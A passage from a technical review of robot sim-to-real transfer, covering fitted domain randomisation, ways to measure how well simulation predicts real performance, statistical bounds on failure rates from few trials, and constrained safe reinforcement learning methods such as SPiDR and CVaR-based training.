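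The fitted range for one of the three masses was 2.77 to 3.59 kg, which excluded the true value of 2.71 kg. The policies still worked, so a range can be useful without containing the real robot's value if other parameters compensate. But a wrong torso mass is a mild error, and the test doesn't show that wide ranges could make up for a simulator that leaves out backlash or the flexing of a foot.

The width also depends on how much of the unexplained error the team sets the program to treat as sensor noise. If this amount is too low, the program widens the parameter distribution to fit noise, and if it is too high, the distribution shrinks to a point.

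In a real-world test, a person guided a Panda arm for about 13 seconds as it pushed a box with heavy bolts on one side and bubble wrap on the other, while a motion-tracking system recorded the box. Policies trained on the fitted distribution pushed the box as close as 2 cm to its target and did better than those from earlier methods. Tiboni and colleagues credit the balance between identification and randomisation, but the fitted distribution was very narrow. The box's mass, for example, was 1.065 kg with a standard deviation of about 0.0001 kg. A likelier explanation is that DROPO found better values. Its estimate of the centre of mass was 4 cm from DROID's along one axis, on the other side of the box's middle.

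In a simulated version of the pushing task, wide ranges that nobody had tuned did better than DROID's single estimate. The box's mass, friction and centre of mass changed from one recording to the next, so no single setting could describe it. This result seems to contradict the pendulum study, but Rizvi and Tomar's hidden pendulum stayed the same throughout.

DROPO needs informative recordings, and it also has to set the simulator to each recorded state. Chebotar and colleagues point out that this isn't always possible. In their work with a rope, for example, they couldn't track how it was bent from moment to moment.

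Fickinger and colleagues analysed the general form of this fit in 2025. DROPO approximates it by treating the simulated next states as Gaussian. In the first Hopper result, the fitted distribution narrowed to the true masses, which agrees with Fickinger and colleagues' theorem. If the distribution stays wide despite plentiful data, either the real system varies or the simulator is missing something.

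### When a closer match gives a worse policy

SimOpt and DROPO both try to make the simulator behave more like the robot. But a policy can work without a close match, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *AdaptSim*, choose the distribution by how well the resulting policy does its task:

maximise over φ: J(π_φ, real robot)

where π_φ is the policy trained on φ. Solving this directly would take many real trials, so AdaptSim first practises in simulation. The program picks a simulated world as a stand-in for the real robot, trains a task policy on some distribution and runs it in that world. A second network, the adaptation policy, receives the recorded motion and decides whether to raise, lower or keep the mean of each parameter. Its reward is the task performance that follows. After practice on many such worlds, the team repeats the process with the real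 robot in place of the stand-in. AdaptSim moves the centre of the distribution and leaves its width fixed.

Ren and colleagues compared it with BayesSim, a form of system identification, on a simulated double pendulum. In four tests, the target's parameters lay outside the range that either method could use, so neither could match them exactly. Rewards in the table are scaled so that 0 is the reward of a policy trained with uniform randomisation and 1 is the best achievable with any setting inside the range.

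| Test | Mismatch in motion, BayesSim | Mismatch in motion, AdaptSim | Reward, BayesSim | Reward, AdaptSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | 17.6 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 21.7 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 16.4 | 39.9 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 56.4 | 75.8 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

BayesSim matched the target's motion more closely in every test but earned less reward, though only very slightly less in the fourth. Ren and colleagues suggest that system identification gives up task performance to fit details of the motion that don't matter for the task.

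A real robot arm with a spatula had to scoop thin slices of imitation cucumber off a table. System identification inferred that the slices were cylinders, which is roughly right, but the resulting policy failed every time. AdaptSim's policy succeeded 60% of the time, even though the method wrongly inferred that the slices were ellipsoids. The policy trained on ellipsoids lifted the spatula later, so the slice didn't slip off. These success rates are averages over only five trials, so 60% probably means three successes.

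Uniform randomisation did worse than AdaptSim in all the simulated pushing and scooping tests. In pushing, for example, uniform randomisation scored 0.68 and AdaptSim scored 0.95 when the target lay inside the training range. The policy chooses a single push or scoop in these tasks, so it can't adapt during an attempt.

AdaptSim needs real trials in which someone can measure the task reward. When pushing a heavy bottle to a target, it scored about 0.83 out of 1 after 16 real trials, while learning directly on the robot took 40 to reach a similar level. However, system identification was slightly better at pushing when the target lay inside the simulator's range (0.98 against 0.95), and AdaptSim had no advantage when scooping real Brussels sprouts. Ren and colleagues suspect the sprouts behaved too differently from anything in the adaptation policy's training.

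Rizvi and Tomar argue that AdaptSim's results don't conflict with theirs, because their own simulator could represent the target exactly. They make the same point about the random forces that Valassakis and colleagues used on a real arm with structural mismatch. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by adding structural mismatch to the pendulum and repeating the comparison. Rizvi and Tomar leave that to future work. They also didn't include a method that adapts its range from data, such as SimOpt or DROPO.

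## Measuring performance on the real robot

Only trials on the physical robot can show how well a policy works there, however the team chose its randomisation ranges. Real trials are slow, so most teams run few of them and do the rest of their testing in simulation. Simulated tests are more useful when a policy's success rate falls little between simulation and reality, and when the policy that does best in simulation also does best on the robot.

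### Why a good ranking can hide a large drop

The fall in success rate is a version of the performance gap that Aljalbout and colleagues define using return. A team can measure this gap with one policy but needs several to check the ranking.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) for this check. If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ on the robot, the SRCC is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

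SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² )

Here s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all the policies. The SRCC is 1 if the points (sᵢ, rᵢ) lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relationship.

Suppose a team tests three policies in both settings:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
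| A | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| B | 80% | 25% | 55 points |
| C | 90% | 45% | 45 points |

The averages are 80 and 30. The deviations from them are −10, 0 and 10 in simulation and −10, −5 and 15 on the robot. The top of the fraction is therefore 100 + 0 + 150 = 250, the bottom is √(200 × 350) ≈ 265, and the SRCC is about 0.94. A team that picks the policy with the highest simulated score will correctly pick C. But C fails in 55% of its real trials, compared with 10% in simulation. Subtracting the same amount from every real score, or halving them all, would leave the SRCC unchanged, so a high SRCC does not show how often the robot will fail.

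A low SRCC can also be misleading. Suppose three other policies succeed 88%, 90% and 92% of the time in simulation, and 90%, 88% and 86% of the time on the robot. The SRCC is −1, the worst possible, yet the policy with the highest simulated score is only 4 percentage points below the best policy on the robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the correlation can be unstable when policies have similar real success rates.

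*SimFoundry* (2026) therefore also reports the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure takes the largest difference in real score between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences over all policies. The result is 0 for A, B and C, and (4 + 2 + 4) / 3 ≈ 3.3 points for the other three.

### Nine navigation policies in a scanned room

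Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation policies on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot had to drive to a given point and stop within 20 cm of it. The team set up cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room in three arrangements, scanned each one in 3D, and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. In each arrangement, every policy attempted five journeys three times each, both in the room and in simulation. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, and the 405 simulated runs took under a minute.

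With the simulator settings from a 2019 navigation competition, the SRCC for success was only 0.18. Almost every policy succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. One reason was that the simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, and the policies had learned to use this to cut corners. The real robot's bump sensors made it stop on contact.

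The team then tried 22 simulator settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements, to find the highest SRCC. Turning off both sliding and noise raised the SRCC for success to 0.844. They also scored each policy on how direct its successful routes were. By that score, simulation put five of the 36 policy pairs in the wrong order, down from nine. The average drop from simulation to reality also disappeared, with the policies averaging 0.52 in the corrected simulator and 0.57 in the real room.

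The SRCC of 0.844 is probably too high, because Kadian and colleagues used the same nine policies to choose the settings and to calculate the correlation. Nine policies is also a small sample, so even without the tuning, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.41 to 0.97.

Later studies also found that the simulated test has to resemble the real one. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), scores on a general simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real performance, compared with 0.895 for simulations built to match the real tasks. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four kinds of robot-arm policy on three tasks, tested in detailed replicas of the real scenes. Its simulated and real success rates were also nearly equal. These policies normally learn from demonstrations, so the result is evidence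 about testing in replica scenes, not about training with domain randomisation.

### Recent policies in both settings

Simulation gave a good ranking of Iannotta and colleagues' box-pushing policies, but the policies performed much worse on the real robot. The team compared four designs, three of which estimated the box's properties, in 60 real trials per trained policy.

When the box's centre of mass stayed fixed, the four designs succeeded 93% to 99% of the time in simulation and 69% to 78% of the time on the arm. When it varied, they succeeded 59% to 78% of the time in simulation and 31% to 48% on the arm. The SRCC across the four designs works out at about 0.8 with a fixed centre of mass and 0.9 with a varying one, although four points are too few for a reliable figure. In both cases, the design with the highest success rate in simulation also had the highest on the arm, although it tied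 with another design there when the centre of mass was fixed.

The real boxes weighed between 276 and 824 g, inside the training range, so mass alone doesn't explain the drop. Friction might explain it. Iannotta and colleagues couldn't easily measure friction on the three real surfaces, so they couldn't be sure how well their test conditions represented the range used in training. They therefore recommend testing on several combinations of box and surface.

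An older navigation policy also did worse in reality than in simulation. Horváth, Erdős and colleagues (2022), in *Object Detection Using Sim2Real Domain Randomization for Robotic Applications*, describe a policy by Devo and colleagues that had to find an object in a maze. It was trained with random wall heights, textures and lighting, and succeeded in 72% of simulated attempts and 46% of real ones. FetchMan's measured drop, from 83% to 73%, was smaller.

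Simulation can also rank policies in the wrong order. OpenAI's policy trained with manually chosen randomisation ranges was slightly better at turning a block in simulation than the one trained with automatic ranges, but far worse on the real hand.

*UEREBot* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that walks to a goal while dodging fast-moving obstacles by crouching, jumping away or stepping aside. Over 200 real trials, indoors and outdoors, it scored 75%, 70% and 64% on three measures of success, all lower than in simulation. The study attributes the drop partly to noisy or missing sensor readings and to obstacles being briefly hidden from view, which made the robot's predictions less reliable. Real ground was also more complex than simulated ground. A robot that fails in a quarter to a third of its trials would not be reliable enough to work near people, although *UEREBot* calls this reliable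 transfer.

Higher success rates usually come from a narrower set of conditions. In *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (2026), a Noetix E1 humanoid running a policy zero-shot tried to climb over low, middle and high obstacles ten times each. It failed once, on the middle obstacle, when it lost the support of its arm. It also completed four of five courses that combined obstacles. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), which compares policies trained with and without a penalty for stepping on edges, a humanoid slipped and fell after stepping on the edge of a stair.

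### What a set of trials can show

Ten successes in ten trials, as on the low parkour obstacle, may sound close to proof that the robot can do the task. To see how little it rules out, suppose the robot's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The probability that n trials in a row all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a run without failures is unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

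p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a robot that fails one time in four. Showing that a robot falls less than once in 1,000 walks takes about 3,000 walks without a fall, and showing that it falls less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. At six minutes per trial, the pace of Kadian and colleagues' navigation tests, 30,000 trials would take 375 eight-hour days.

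Each failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate p. If k trials out of n fail, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would happen 5% of the time. The parkour robot's nine successes in ten on the middle obstacle give a bound of 39%, and its four successes in five on the combined courses give 66%. To support the claim of one failure in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 trials if none failed and about 47,000 if one did.

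Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, which can give a false impression of certainty. *TTT-Parkour* (2026) uses 1,000 simulated trials per condition for each of three random seeds, but only five trials per condition on the real robot. If every trial in a condition succeeded, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 0.1% in the simulator and 45% on the robot.

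Each bound holds only for the conditions the team sampled, in the proportions it sampled them. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies two-legged robots whose load or floor lies outside the training range, including loads of up to 80% of the robot's weight and a floor covered in oil. A thousand successful walks on dry floors without a load would not bound the failure rate under those conditions.

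The trials also have to be independent, and robot trials often aren't. Iannotta and colleagues' 60 trials per policy used only three surfaces. If failure depends mainly on the surface, a team may learn little more about a new surface from those 60 trials than from three. Wear is another problem, because a robot's joints may be looser in the last trial than in the first. If the team retrains the policy, the new policy's failure rate is unknown, so the old trials don't count towards its bound.

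### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

The average result in simulation is precise but may be wrong, while the average of a few real trials is right on average but imprecise. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from outside robotics, combines the two. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robot policies in a system they call SureSim. In its simplest form, it works like this:

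1. The team draws n test conditions at random, for example an object and its starting position. It runs the policy once in each condition on the real robot and once in a matching simulation. The real score is Yᵢ and the simulated score is fᵢ, both between 0 and 1.
2. It draws N further conditions from the same distribution and runs those only in simulation.
3. It takes the average score from the simulation-only runs and corrects it by the average difference found in the paired runs:

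estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

Suppose 1,000 simulated runs have an average score of 0.80. In 60 paired runs, the simulated average is 0.78 and the real average is 0.55, a difference of −0.23. The estimate of the real robot's average score is 0.80 − 0.23 = 0.57. Any average error in the simulated scores enters the two terms with opposite signs and cancels, so the estimate is right on average however inaccurate the simulator is.

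A bad simulator does, however, make the estimate less precise. The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

compared with Var(Y)/n for the real trials alone. With enough simulated runs, the first term almost vanishes. The method then helps only if Y − f varies less than Y does, which means that the simulator has to predict which conditions the robot will find hard. If the real and simulated scores are equally spread out, Var(Y − f) is 2(1 − ρ)Var(Y), where ρ is the correlation between them, so ρ has to be above 0.5.

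This ρ compares test conditions for one policy, whereas the SRCC compares different policies. A simulator can rank policies well and still predict poorly which objects a particular policy will drop.

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a real Franka Panda arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the other was π0, a general-purpose robot policy that they had trained further on seven objects. They gave partial credit on each run, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp. They used 60 paired tests, and for the tomato policy each test averaged five real runs with the same object.

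| Test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy on other objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulated tests narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. In the last row, the team had left out the hardest starting position. The remaining differences in real performance were too subtle for the simulator to predict, so even thousands of simulated runs did not help.

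The guarantee assumes that every test condition, real or simulated, comes from the same distribution, and that the team randomly chooses which ones to run on the real robot. The experiments on the real arm didn't fully meet this assumption. The paired tests used copies of the 120 real objects, but the simulation-only tests used models from an online collection, after the team had removed those unlike the real objects. If the objects in the collection were easier or harder to grasp than the real ones, the correction wouldn't remove the difference. Badithela and colleagues say that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

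*Beyond Binary Success* (2026), one of two papers with that title, describes MetaFine, an evaluation system that adopted the same estimator for fine manipulation.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a related method that multiplies the simulated scores by a coefficient β before making the correction. With the best β, n paired tests and k simulation-only tests, the variance is

(1 − ρ² k/(k + n)) Var(Y)/n

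In theory this is never worse than using the real tests alone, because the best β is zero when the simulator has no predictive value. But β has to be estimated from the data, which introduces a small error.

The gain differed greatly between the two real-world applications. For a self-driving car, the simulator reconstructed recorded drives. At intersections, its predictions of the distance to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995 with the real values, and the method made 138 real tests as informative as 807. For a four-legged robot, the team measured how closely the robot followed velocity commands in 200 real runs of two seconds each. The correlation with simulation was only 0.07, and the method reduced the variance by about 0.3%.

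Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the 200 paired runs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. They say the same precision without simulation would have required 38% more real tests. But the variance fell by only about 6%, equivalent to running about 6% more tests. The 38% figure seems to leave out the 50 runs used to train the model.

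None of this greatly reduces the number of real trials needed to show that failures are very rare. Suppose the simulator predicts no failures and the robot doesn't fail in any of 60 paired trials. By the same formula as before, the true rate at which the robot fails while the simulation succeeds could still be as high as 4.9%. A million more simulated successes wouldn't lower that bound, because they give no evidence about failures that the simulator doesn't reproduce. Without further assumptions about the simulator, showing that the robot fails less than once in 10,000 trials still takes about 30,000 real trials. Luo and colleagues note that their method estimates averages, and that validating a system also requires measuring rare, severe outcomes and testing known kinds of failure.

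Choosing real trials more carefully also reduces the number needed. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) works with a budget of 100 real trials and uses the results so far to choose the next camera position, table height and object position to test. Trials chosen this way aren't a random sample, so the simple formula for a run of successes doesn't apply to them.

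### Selective reporting and shared tests

These calculations assume that the team reports every trial. Suppose it trains five policies that each succeed 70% of the time, tests each one ten times and publishes only the best result. There is a 55% chance that at least one will succeed nine or ten times, so the published policy will often look much better than it is. This can happen without dishonesty, since a team may treat a bad run as a hardware fault or stop testing after a good streak.

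Reporting only the best training run can double the apparent success rate. In Iannotta and colleagues' results with a varied centre of mass, one design averaged 31% success over three training runs but reached 63% in its best run.

It is hard to know how common selective reporting is in robotics, since unpublished trials leave no record, but small samples without statistical analysis are common. A second 2026 paper titled *Beyond Binary Success*, on comparing robot policies, says that tests of robot manipulation are often limited to 10–60 trials, and that papers often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid.

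Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare because each team defines success differently. The parkour robot had to land stably without help. The robot in *TTT-Parkour* had to reach the end platform without falling or touching the ground. For LoCoBot, Kadian and colleagues allowed up to 40 collisions per journey, so the robot could collide several times and still succeed if it stopped in the right place. A success rate alone therefore doesn't show how often a robot hit something or broke another safety constraint.

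Shared tests on real hardware would make results easier to compare and selective reporting harder. Some now exist for robot arms. Badithela and colleagues describe AutoEval, which resets the scene and judges the outcome automatically, and RoboArena, in which a network of evaluators compares pairs of policies on a standard robot platform.

Shared results also help to check simulators. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated scores for picking up objects with 752 real tests from RoboArena and found a correlation of 0.96. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but much less certain because there were fewer real tests. The studies of walking robots had no such common test, and each used its own robot, course and definition of a fall.

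## Why a safe average in simulation can be unsafe on the robot

Real trials are too slow to show that a robot almost never fails, so some teams try to make the policy safe during training. If they deduct reward for every fall, the policy can still make up the lost points by moving faster, and someone has to decide how many points to deduct for each fall. A constrained decision process avoids this by counting unsafe events separately from reward.

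### A budget for unsafe events

At each step the simulator returns a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 when the robot falls or hits something, and 0 otherwise. Write C(π, ξ) for the expected total cost of policy π in world ξ, with later costs discounted in the same way as later rewards. For a single simulated world, training solves

maximise over π: J(π, ξ), subject to C(π, ξ) ≤ d

where the budget d is the most expected cost allowed. No amount of extra reward can make up for going over it. One solver, CRPO, estimates the cost before each update. If the estimate is above d, the update lowers the cost, and otherwise it raises the reward.

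The randomised version averages both quantities over the simulated worlds:

maximise over π: E over ξ ~ μ of J(π, ξ), subject to E over ξ ~ μ of C(π, ξ) ≤ d

A limit on average falls stops a policy from exceeding that limit to gain speed, but the policy can still fall often in some simulated worlds if it rarely falls in others. Suppose training uses 100 equally likely floors, an episode ends at the first fall, and the limit is an average of 0.02 falls per episode, ignoring discounting. The table compares two policies by their falls per episode.

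| Policy | Average over all 100 floors | Average over its worst ten floors | Its worst floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in 2% of episodes on every floor | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Never falls on 98 floors, always falls on the other 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 |

Both policies meet the budget, but a robot that works in one building may have the same floor every day. If that floor is one of the two bad ones, the robot falls every time under the second policy. The figure of 0.02 is correct for a floor drawn at random from the training distribution, but it doesn't describe any particular floor. Engineers also rarely choose that distribution to match how common each floor is in reality.

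A smaller budget can protect every floor if the simulation has a fixed number of them. Costs can't be negative, so an average of 0.0002 over 100 floors, or one fall in 5,000 simulated episodes, guarantees at most 0.02 on each floor. If friction can take any value in a range, no budget above zero protects every floor, because the robot could still fall every time within a very narrow band of friction values. The theorems of Chen and colleagues don't provide this protection, since they bound lost return rather than cost and assume that one of the simulated worlds matches the real robot.

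### Accurate simulators and an unsafe action

The training in this example at least included the bad floors. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which randomisation leads to an unsafe action even though every simulator is close to reality.

The policy chooses once between actions A and B. Each action leads at random to one of two states, where the system then stays. One state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the costly state from the second step onwards gives a total reward and a total cost of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 each. The table uses an error of 0.1 between the simulated and real probabilities and a budget of 5.4.

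| Action | Chance of the costly state in simulation | Expected cost in simulation | Chance of the costly state in reality | Expected cost in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

Reward and cost are equal here, so training picks A, the action with the highest cost that the budget allows. A meets the budget exactly in simulation but exceeds it in reality, where B would have been safe. Any smaller error above zero has the same effect.

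All the simulators in the example are identical, so changing the randomisation distribution would make no difference. The example is contrived because its budget leaves no margin for error, but the same pressure exists in ordinary training. If walking faster earns more reward and also causes more falls, training will increase the policy's speed until its simulated cost reaches the budget. Any underestimate of the cost then puts the real robot over budget.

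### How far real cost can exceed simulated cost

As and colleagues prove a bound on the underestimate:

real cost ≤ E over ξ ~ μ of C(π, ξ) + (γL / (1 − γ)) × D̄

Here D̄ is the average model error over the states and actions the policy visits in simulation. The error for one state and action is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. L measures how sharply the expected future cost on the real system changes between nearby states.

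In the example with actions A and B, L is 10. The model error is 0.1 at the first step and zero afterwards. The first step has a tenth of the discounted weight, so D̄ is 0.01, and the second term is (0.9 × 10 / 0.1) × 0.01 = 0.9. For A, the bound is 5.4 + 0.9 = 6.3, which equals the real cost. For B, it is 4.5 + 0.9 = 5.4, which is within the budget.

Training could therefore find the safe action if the cost included the error term. More generally, As and colleagues prove that if the penalty added to the cost is at least as large as the error term, any policy that meets the budget in simulation also meets it on the real system.

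The bound can be very loose for a walking robot. A robot leaning just short of its tipping point and one leaning just past it are in almost the same state but have very different futures, which makes L large. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound also multiplies L by 99. A penalty that large could leave no policy within the budget, and the theorem applies only if at least one policy is.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) gives a related bound for a policy that receives an estimate of its environment based on real measurements. The deployed cost is at most the budget d plus a term proportional to the expected error in that estimate. The robot may therefore exceed its budget, but the limit on the excess shrinks as the estimate improves.

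### Penalising disagreement between simulators

Nobody can compute the model error without knowing how the real robot behaves. SPiDR uses the disagreement between randomised simulators instead:

1. The program draws a world ξ for each simulated robot, as in ordinary domain randomisation. It also draws n further worlds for comparison.
2. The policy chooses an action, and the robot's own simulator computes the next state, the reward and the cost c.
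3. The program applies the same action from the same state in the n comparison worlds and records the n next states.
4. It computes the variance of each component of the next state, such as a joint angle, across the comparison worlds. The sum of these variances is the disagreement v.
5. It records a cost of c + λv instead of c, where λ is a weight chosen by the team.
6. A constrained solver such as CRPO trains the policy on the recorded rewards and costs.

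On the earlier pair of floors, with friction of 0.8 and 0.3, a push of 0.3 holds on both, so the simulators give the same result and there is no penalty. A push of 0.5 holds on one floor but slips on the other, so the penalty discourages it. In a simulation of a cart that had to swing up a pole, As and colleagues found that v grew with the strength of the action and was highest near the upright position, where small differences in force determine which way the pole falls.

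On three simulated tasks, eight comparison worlds were enough to keep the safety cost within its budget, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly.

### A race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal in a rectangular arena with obstacles. The cost of hitting an obstacle was the car's kinetic energy, so faster collisions counted for more, and leaving the arena also had a cost. The Go1 had to follow velocity commands. Its cost was 1 at every step in which any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, because extreme joint angles can make the legs hit each other.

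The team trained the policies entirely in simulation, using five random seeds, then tested each policy in five trials on the real car or ten on the real Go1. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines. SPiDR's policies stayed within the budget on both.

The extra caution did little harm to performance. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward because the ordinary policies drove fast and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost about the same amount of reward between simulation and reality. The Go1 result also held when the team replaced the learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), with PPO.

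A third method, RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty), followed the commands in only 12% of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. But RAMU had trained in a single simulated world with its default settings. According to As and colleagues, it might transfer better if combined with domain randomisation, so the comparison shows little about RAMU's treatment of risk.

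The budget for the Go1 robot limited joint angles, not falls. Ten trials without a fall are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a policy that falls in up to 26% of trials.

Two simpler remedies failed. In a simulated version of the car task, the team widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9, but ordinary randomisation still exceeded the cost budget. Training with a tighter budget reduced the cost on the real car, but not by enough, and with a budget of zero the solver couldn't find a policy that satisfied it. As and colleagues point out that a tighter budget acts like the same penalty in every state, so it makes the policy cautious even where the simulator is accurate.

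### Choosing the penalty weight

SPiDR's guarantee holds only if λv is at least as large as the true error term, which is unknown. To choose λ for their real robots, As and colleagues estimated the typical size of v in simulation and picked a range of values of λ that made the penalty about as large as the cost. They then tested policies on the real robot, starting with the largest λ and lowering it until the real cost was close to the budget.

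They argue that the first deployment is already safe if the starting weight is large enough, and that later runs only improve performance. But simulation can't show whether the weight is large enough, and if it isn't, the robot exceeds its budget on the first run. Lowering the weight until the cost nearly reaches the budget also leaves little safety margin. And since the team chose the weights using the same robots on which they report success, the results are weaker evidence that the method would work on a robot it hasn't been tuned for.

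A separate theorem gives conditions under which disagreement reflects the true error. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it states that

largest model error ≤ v + ε + 1/√n + 1/n

where ε limits how far the real system and each simulator can be from the average of all the simulators. The theorem measures this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the real robot can do something that has zero probability in every simulator. A structural mismatch can therefore violate the condition, for example if a block catches in a screw hole that no simulated hand has.

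The theorem also assumes that different parameter settings always produce simulated next states that differ by some minimum amount. Many robot simulators have no randomness once the parameters are set, so different settings may produce exactly the same next state wherever those parameters don't matter. The theorem's constants grow with the number of possible states, which the proof treats as finite, although joint angles are continuous.

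The example with actions A and B shows how sensitive the method can be to the weight λ. The simulators are identical, but the comparison worlds still return different states because the next state is random. With many comparison worlds, v comes to 0.24 for A and 0.25 for B, so the penalty is slightly larger for the safe action. A weight of exactly 3.6 gives the right choice, because B then costs 4.5 + 0.9 = 5.4 and A costs about 6.3. A smaller weight lets the policy choose A some of the time and break the real budget, while a larger one rules out both actions. Real tasks usually allow a wider range of weights, but the right weight still depends on the unknown error.

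### Errors that all the simulators share

Disagreement between simulators can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose the simulators use friction values of 0.8 and 0.3, but the real floor has a friction of 0.2. A push of 0.3 holds in both simulators, so v is zero and the policy learns that the push is safe, but on the real floor it slips. Backlash in the gears can go undetected in the same way if no simulator models it.

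*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes how a legged robot can fail when the randomisation ranges are badly placed. If the simulated friction is too high, the policy relies on grip the real floor doesn't provide, and the robot slips and falls. If the simulated payload is too heavy, the policy holds the body too high and the robot tips over. If the payload is too light, the body sits too low, which strains the joints and makes the feet more likely to hit something.

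SPiDR has nevertheless worked despite some errors shared by all its training simulators. In the simulated car task, the training simulators left out the forces between tyre and ground, which the test simulator included. SPiDR was the only method tested that stayed within the budget. A likely reason is that the training simulators' predictions differed most for fast, abrupt driving, which is also where the missing tyre forces matter most.

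The other five simulated tasks tested each policy with variation absent from training, such as a longer torso or less friction. SPiDR met the budget on all five, while ordinary randomisation failed to meet it on any. This is good evidence that a policy which avoids states where its simulators disagree also avoids many of the errors they share. Avoiding those states wouldn't help with a hazard in a state where the simulators agree, such as when the robot walks slowly across an oily floor.

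### Training for the worst world or the worst tenth

Another response is to stop averaging. Worst-case training requires a policy to meet the budget in every world of a chosen set Ξ:

maximise over π: min over ξ in Ξ of J(π, ξ), subject to max over ξ in Ξ of C(π, ξ) ≤ d

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls such a set the uncertainty set and describes it as all system behaviour that is plausible given the data. The policy that always falls on two of the 100 floors has a worst-case cost of 1, so this constraint rules it out no matter how rare those floors are.

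The disadvantage is that one implausible world can determine the whole policy. Suppose someone adds a floor with friction of 0.05 to the set. Under the earlier scoring, a policy without memory can then never push harder than 0.05, so it earns 0.5 points per stride even on floors where earning 5 would be safe.

Worst-case problems are also hard to solve, because the worst world can change whenever the policy does, and the worst world for reward may not be the worst for cost. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) allows very general uncertainty sets, but it assumes a program can already compute the worst-case value of a policy.

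Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the average and the worst case. It is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, for a chosen α. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary average, and shrinking it towards zero approaches the worst case. With α = 0.1, the policy that always falls on two floors has a CVaR of 0.2, ten times the budget. But a policy that always falls on one floor in 1,000 would still be within the budget, because its average over the worst 100 floors is only 0.01.

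Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, applied this idea to randomised simulation. In each round, the program drew 240 worlds and ran the policy once in each. For the first 100 rounds it updated the policy using all the runs, because using only the worst ones from the start made learning unstable. After that, it used only the runs with the lowest returns.

The tests were entirely in simulation. One task used the one-legged Hopper, with varying torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. A return above 2,500 meant roughly that the robot hopped to the end of the episode without falling.

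| Share of runs used for updates | Average return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
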